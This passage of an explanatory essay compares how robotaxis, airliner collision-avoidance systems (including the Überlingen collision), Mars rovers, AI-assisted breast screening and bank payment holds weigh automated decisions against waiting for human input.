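Robotaxis may have a better source of information about school buses than a remote agent. Koopman suggests that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking apps to keep its cars away from the buses. School Bus Fleet reports on a system from HAAS Alert that lets buses send in-vehicle alerts to approaching drivers. If robotaxis could receive these alerts, a bus could alert them directly when it had stopped for children. But a car could not assume that no bus had stopped just because it received no alert,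 since some buses would lack the equipment and some messages would fail to arrive.

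## How do systems outside driving handle slow human input?

Airliners, Mars rovers, hospitals and banks also rely on software that sometimes needs a person's judgement. An airline crew about to collide with another aircraft has no time to consult anyone on the ground, but a bank can hold a suspicious payment for days while its staff ring the customer.

### Airliners on a collision course

Air traffic controllers on the ground normally keep aircraft apart. In case controllers fail, airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) as a last resort. It uses radio replies from nearby aircraft to estimate the time until each one is closest. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, TCAS II works independently of the controllers' equipment.

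TCAS first issues a *traffic advisory*, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction about climbing or descending. When both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate so that they don't send both crews the same way. The FAA gives these alert thresholds, in seconds before closest approach:

| Altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
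|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 feet | 20 s | None |
| 1,000–2,350 feet | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350–5,000 feet | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000–20,000 feet | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 s | 35 s |

TCAS is designed for a pilot who starts to respond within five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute. In 35 seconds, the aircraft moves about 710 feet. At normal cruising altitudes, TCAS is designed to produce a vertical gap of at least 600 feet. If the pilot first spent ten seconds asking a controller for advice, the aircraft would move only about 460 feet in that time.

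An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so it has no holding action. The collision-avoidance software therefore decides what to do, and the pilot carries out the decision. Pilots cannot reliably judge the software's instruction, called a resolution advisory, in the time available, so they must follow it even if it looks unnecessary, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew has reported an advisory, the air traffic controller must not try to change the aircraft's path.

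#### The Überlingen collision

The rules were less clear on 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had been cruising at 36,000 feet under the control of the same centre in Zurich. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau, gives the sequence to the second:

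| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev crew and "descend" to the Boeing crew |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev crew |

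The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The controller also told them the Boeing was to their right when it was on their left.

Either instruction might have worked alone. The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their cruising altitude, so the Tupolev would have passed well beneath the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. But the Boeing's crew correctly followed TCAS and descended too. The controller did not know about the Boeing's descent when he gave his instructions.

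BFU names the controller's late reaction and the Tupolev crew's descent as the immediate causes. It also blames incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS, and managers who for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. Understaffing therefore contributed to the delay in getting human help, but more staff would not have settled whether a crew should obey the controller or TCAS.

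#### Does the system work?

A later version of TCAS II can reverse its advisories in more situations, including when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. The FAA reports that, in safety studies, aircraft with TCAS had less than a tenth of the near-collisions they would have had without it. The studies also found that TCAS could cause a few near-collisions, and that its benefit depended on pilots responding in the way the software was designed for.

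Many pilots do not promptly follow resolution advisories, the instructions a cockpit collision-avoidance system gives. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski assessed radar data covering nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of advisories as "followed". Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third incorrectly. A method that allows for the time an aircraft needs to change direction gives a higher figure, 55% after eight seconds. Both results show that even a person sitting at the controls may not respond correctly within seconds.

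Airbus promotes a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and the pilot's flight guidance to help crews follow the advisories. This is sensible because the crew has so little time, but it makes a wrong advisory harder to catch.

### Mars rovers

A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on where the planets are. A rover that sent a question to Earth would therefore wait 6 to 44 minutes for the reply, even if an engineer answered instantly.

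Unlike an airliner, a rover can stop. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) reports that Perseverance drove a record 411.7 m on 19 June 2025 in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, or about 1.6 m a minute. Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously* reports that the rover can scan for hazards up to 50 feet (15 m) ahead, which it would take nearly ten minutes to cover at that speed.

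A rover could safely stop for advice at every doubtful rock, but the mission would lose a lot of time. If Perseverance had asked a question every 15 m on its record drive and waited 20 minutes for each reply, the 27 questions would have added nine hours. In practice the waits would be longer, because rovers mostly communicate through orbiters that pass overhead only a few times a day.

Engineers send the Perseverance Mars rover its instructions in batches so that it doesn't have to wait for each one. IFLScience's *Perseverance Just Completed a Marathon on Mars* explains that they plot a course each day, and the rover then handles unexpected obstacles itself. The daily plan is asynchronous. Steering around a rock could be too, but engineers leave it to the rover because waiting for instructions would waste the day.

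By 28 May 2025, Perseverance had driven slightly further than the older rover Curiosity, in about a third of the time. Its faster onboard computing partly explains this, since the rover did about 90% of its driving autonomously. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of autonomy, because Perseverance's mission also planned long drives between sampling sites.

In December 2025, generative AI planned two of Perseverance's drives, a job that people on Earth normally do, according to *NASA's Perseverance Mars rover completes its 1st drive planned by AI*. An animation in JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows that the rover still considered several paths as it drove. The AI saved people work on the slow job of planning the drives, but the rover's own software still made the quick decisions along the way.

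#### Safe mode

When a fault is too unusual for the rover to handle, it enters *safe mode*, in which it stops most activities, maintains its power and communications, and waits for engineers. Curiosity did this on 2 July 2016 and resumed full operations about a week later. The likely cause was a mismatch in the software that transfers camera images. The wait delayed the scientists' work but did not endanger the rover, because there was no traffic around it.

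Even a rover on Mars can face a deadline, such as the approach of winter. In 2009, an older rover, Spirit, broke through a crust and sank into soft sand. Engineers spent months practising with test rovers on Earth before they tried to drive it out, because a hasty manoeuvre could have buried the wheels deeper. Spirit was still stuck as winter approached, and it could not tilt its solar panels towards the low sun. NASA last heard from it in March 2010.

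### Medical scans

Software that reads medical scans can mark suspicious areas, move urgent cases up a radiologist's list, or decide how many radiologists should read a scan. A scan can stay on the list indefinitely, but the patient may get worse in the meantime, so the deadline for reading it depends on the patient's condition. A routine breast scan can usually wait for days, while a scan that shows bleeding in the brain needs attention within minutes.

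MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, tested software in breast cancer screening. Normally, two radiologists read each scan. In the trial's AI group, the software estimated the risk of cancer and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read each high-risk scan, and usually only one read each lower-risk scan. A radiologist still read every scan, and people decided which women to call back.

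| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the software. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, are strong evidence that the software saved work without making screening less accurate. The trial's main aim was to check that the number of cancers found between screenings did not rise. The number fell, but the drop was small enough that it could be due to chance. The trial counted readings, so it did not show how much sooner women got their results.

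The software reduces the workload by requesting a second opinion only on cases where one is most likely to help. Waymo can similarly shorten its agents' queue by letting its cars cross junctions without an agent's confirmation when the traffic lights are out. But a hospital can still have a radiologist look at every case, because a waiting scan does not block traffic as a stopped car can.

Reordering the list is different, because the total work stays the same. Suppose a radiologist takes five minutes per scan and a scan showing a brain bleed is fifteenth on the list. The radiologist would reach it after 70 minutes. If the software moves it to the front, the radiologist starts on it at once, and the 14 patients ahead of it each wait five minutes longer. That is a good trade if they are stable. But if the software misses a bleed and moves ten harmless scans ahead of it, that patient waits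 50 minutes longer than without the software.

Software can also mislead the person checking it. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from AI. Very experienced radiologists got 82% right when the suggestion was correct, but about 46% when it was wrong. The radiologists did not have to answer within seconds, so more time would not necessarily stop a remote agent from agreeing with a car's mistaken plan.

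### Payment holds

When someone pays by card in a shop, the bank has seconds to approve or refuse the payment, so its software decides. A bank transfer often leaves more time. UK rules normally require the money to arrive by the end of the next business day, but since October 2024 they have let a bank that reasonably suspects fraud hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days after the customer orders it.

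A payment hold is a good holding action because it keeps the money out of a fraudster's reach. Bank staff can also gather better evidence during the wait by calling the customer, checking the recipient's account or contacting the police. When a car waits at a busy junction, by contrast, the remote agent's picture of the scene goes out of date. A payment hold will not help, however, if the fraudster has convinced the customer to insist that the payment is genuine.

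Mistaken holds mostly harm honest customers. A four-day delay might only annoy someone buying a sofa, but it could cause a house purchase to fall through. The UK rules require the bank to tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes. This gives the bank a reason to avoid needless holds, although these payments do not cover every loss.

*Solving the False Positives Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that only one in five card payments flagged as fraud is fraudulent. Suppose the same is true of £1,000 transfers, and that a review always identifies the fraud. Then the bank delays four honest customers for every £1,000 it saves, so the holds are worthwhile if the delay costs each of those customers less than £250 on average.

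More holds are worthwhile when the software raises fewer false alarms. On 1.852 million card payments from a large bank, Wedge and colleagues' model produced 54% fewer false alarms than the bank's existing system. That improvement would raise the limit in the example from £250 to about £540 per honest customer.

### Where driving fits

| Decision | Time available | Holding action | Who decides | Who bears the cost of waiting |
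|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding another aircraft | 15–35 s | None | Software, with the pilot carrying it out | Everyone on both aircraft |
| Steering a rover around a rock | Usually no deadline | Stop | The rover | The mission, in lost time |
| Recovering a rover after a fault | Often days or weeks | Safe mode | Engineers | The mission |
| Reading a scan | Minutes to days | Keep the scan on the list | A radiologist | The patient |
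| Releasing a suspicious transfer | Up to four business days | Hold the money | Bank staff | Mainly the customer |

Vehicle control most resembles aircraft collision avoidance, but allows even less time. A car at 35 mph has about two seconds before it must brake for an object 50 m ahead, while an airline crew at cruising altitude gets a resolution advisory about 35 seconds before closest approach. The car has the advantage that it can usually brake to a stop. The Überlingen collision is a warning against letting a remote person overrule an emergency manoeuvre that the car has already begun, especially if that person cannot yet see what the car is doing.

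Route choice is more like the rover's daily plan. A dispatcher can check tomorrow's road closures today, and the car can keep using its old route if the new one arrives late. A mistake may cause a detour, but the ADS still has to handle whatever it meets on the way.

How long a car can wait for help choosing a manoeuvre depends on where it is. In a parking bay, a car that is unsure how to get out can wait much like a rover in front of a rock. On a busy road, stopping creates a danger that a rover does not face, because other drivers keep arriving. The wait may also harm people who have no connection with the robotaxi company, such as a patient in an ambulance stuck behind the stopped car. Unlike a bank customer, who can call to confirm a payment, the patient cannot do anything to shorten the wait.
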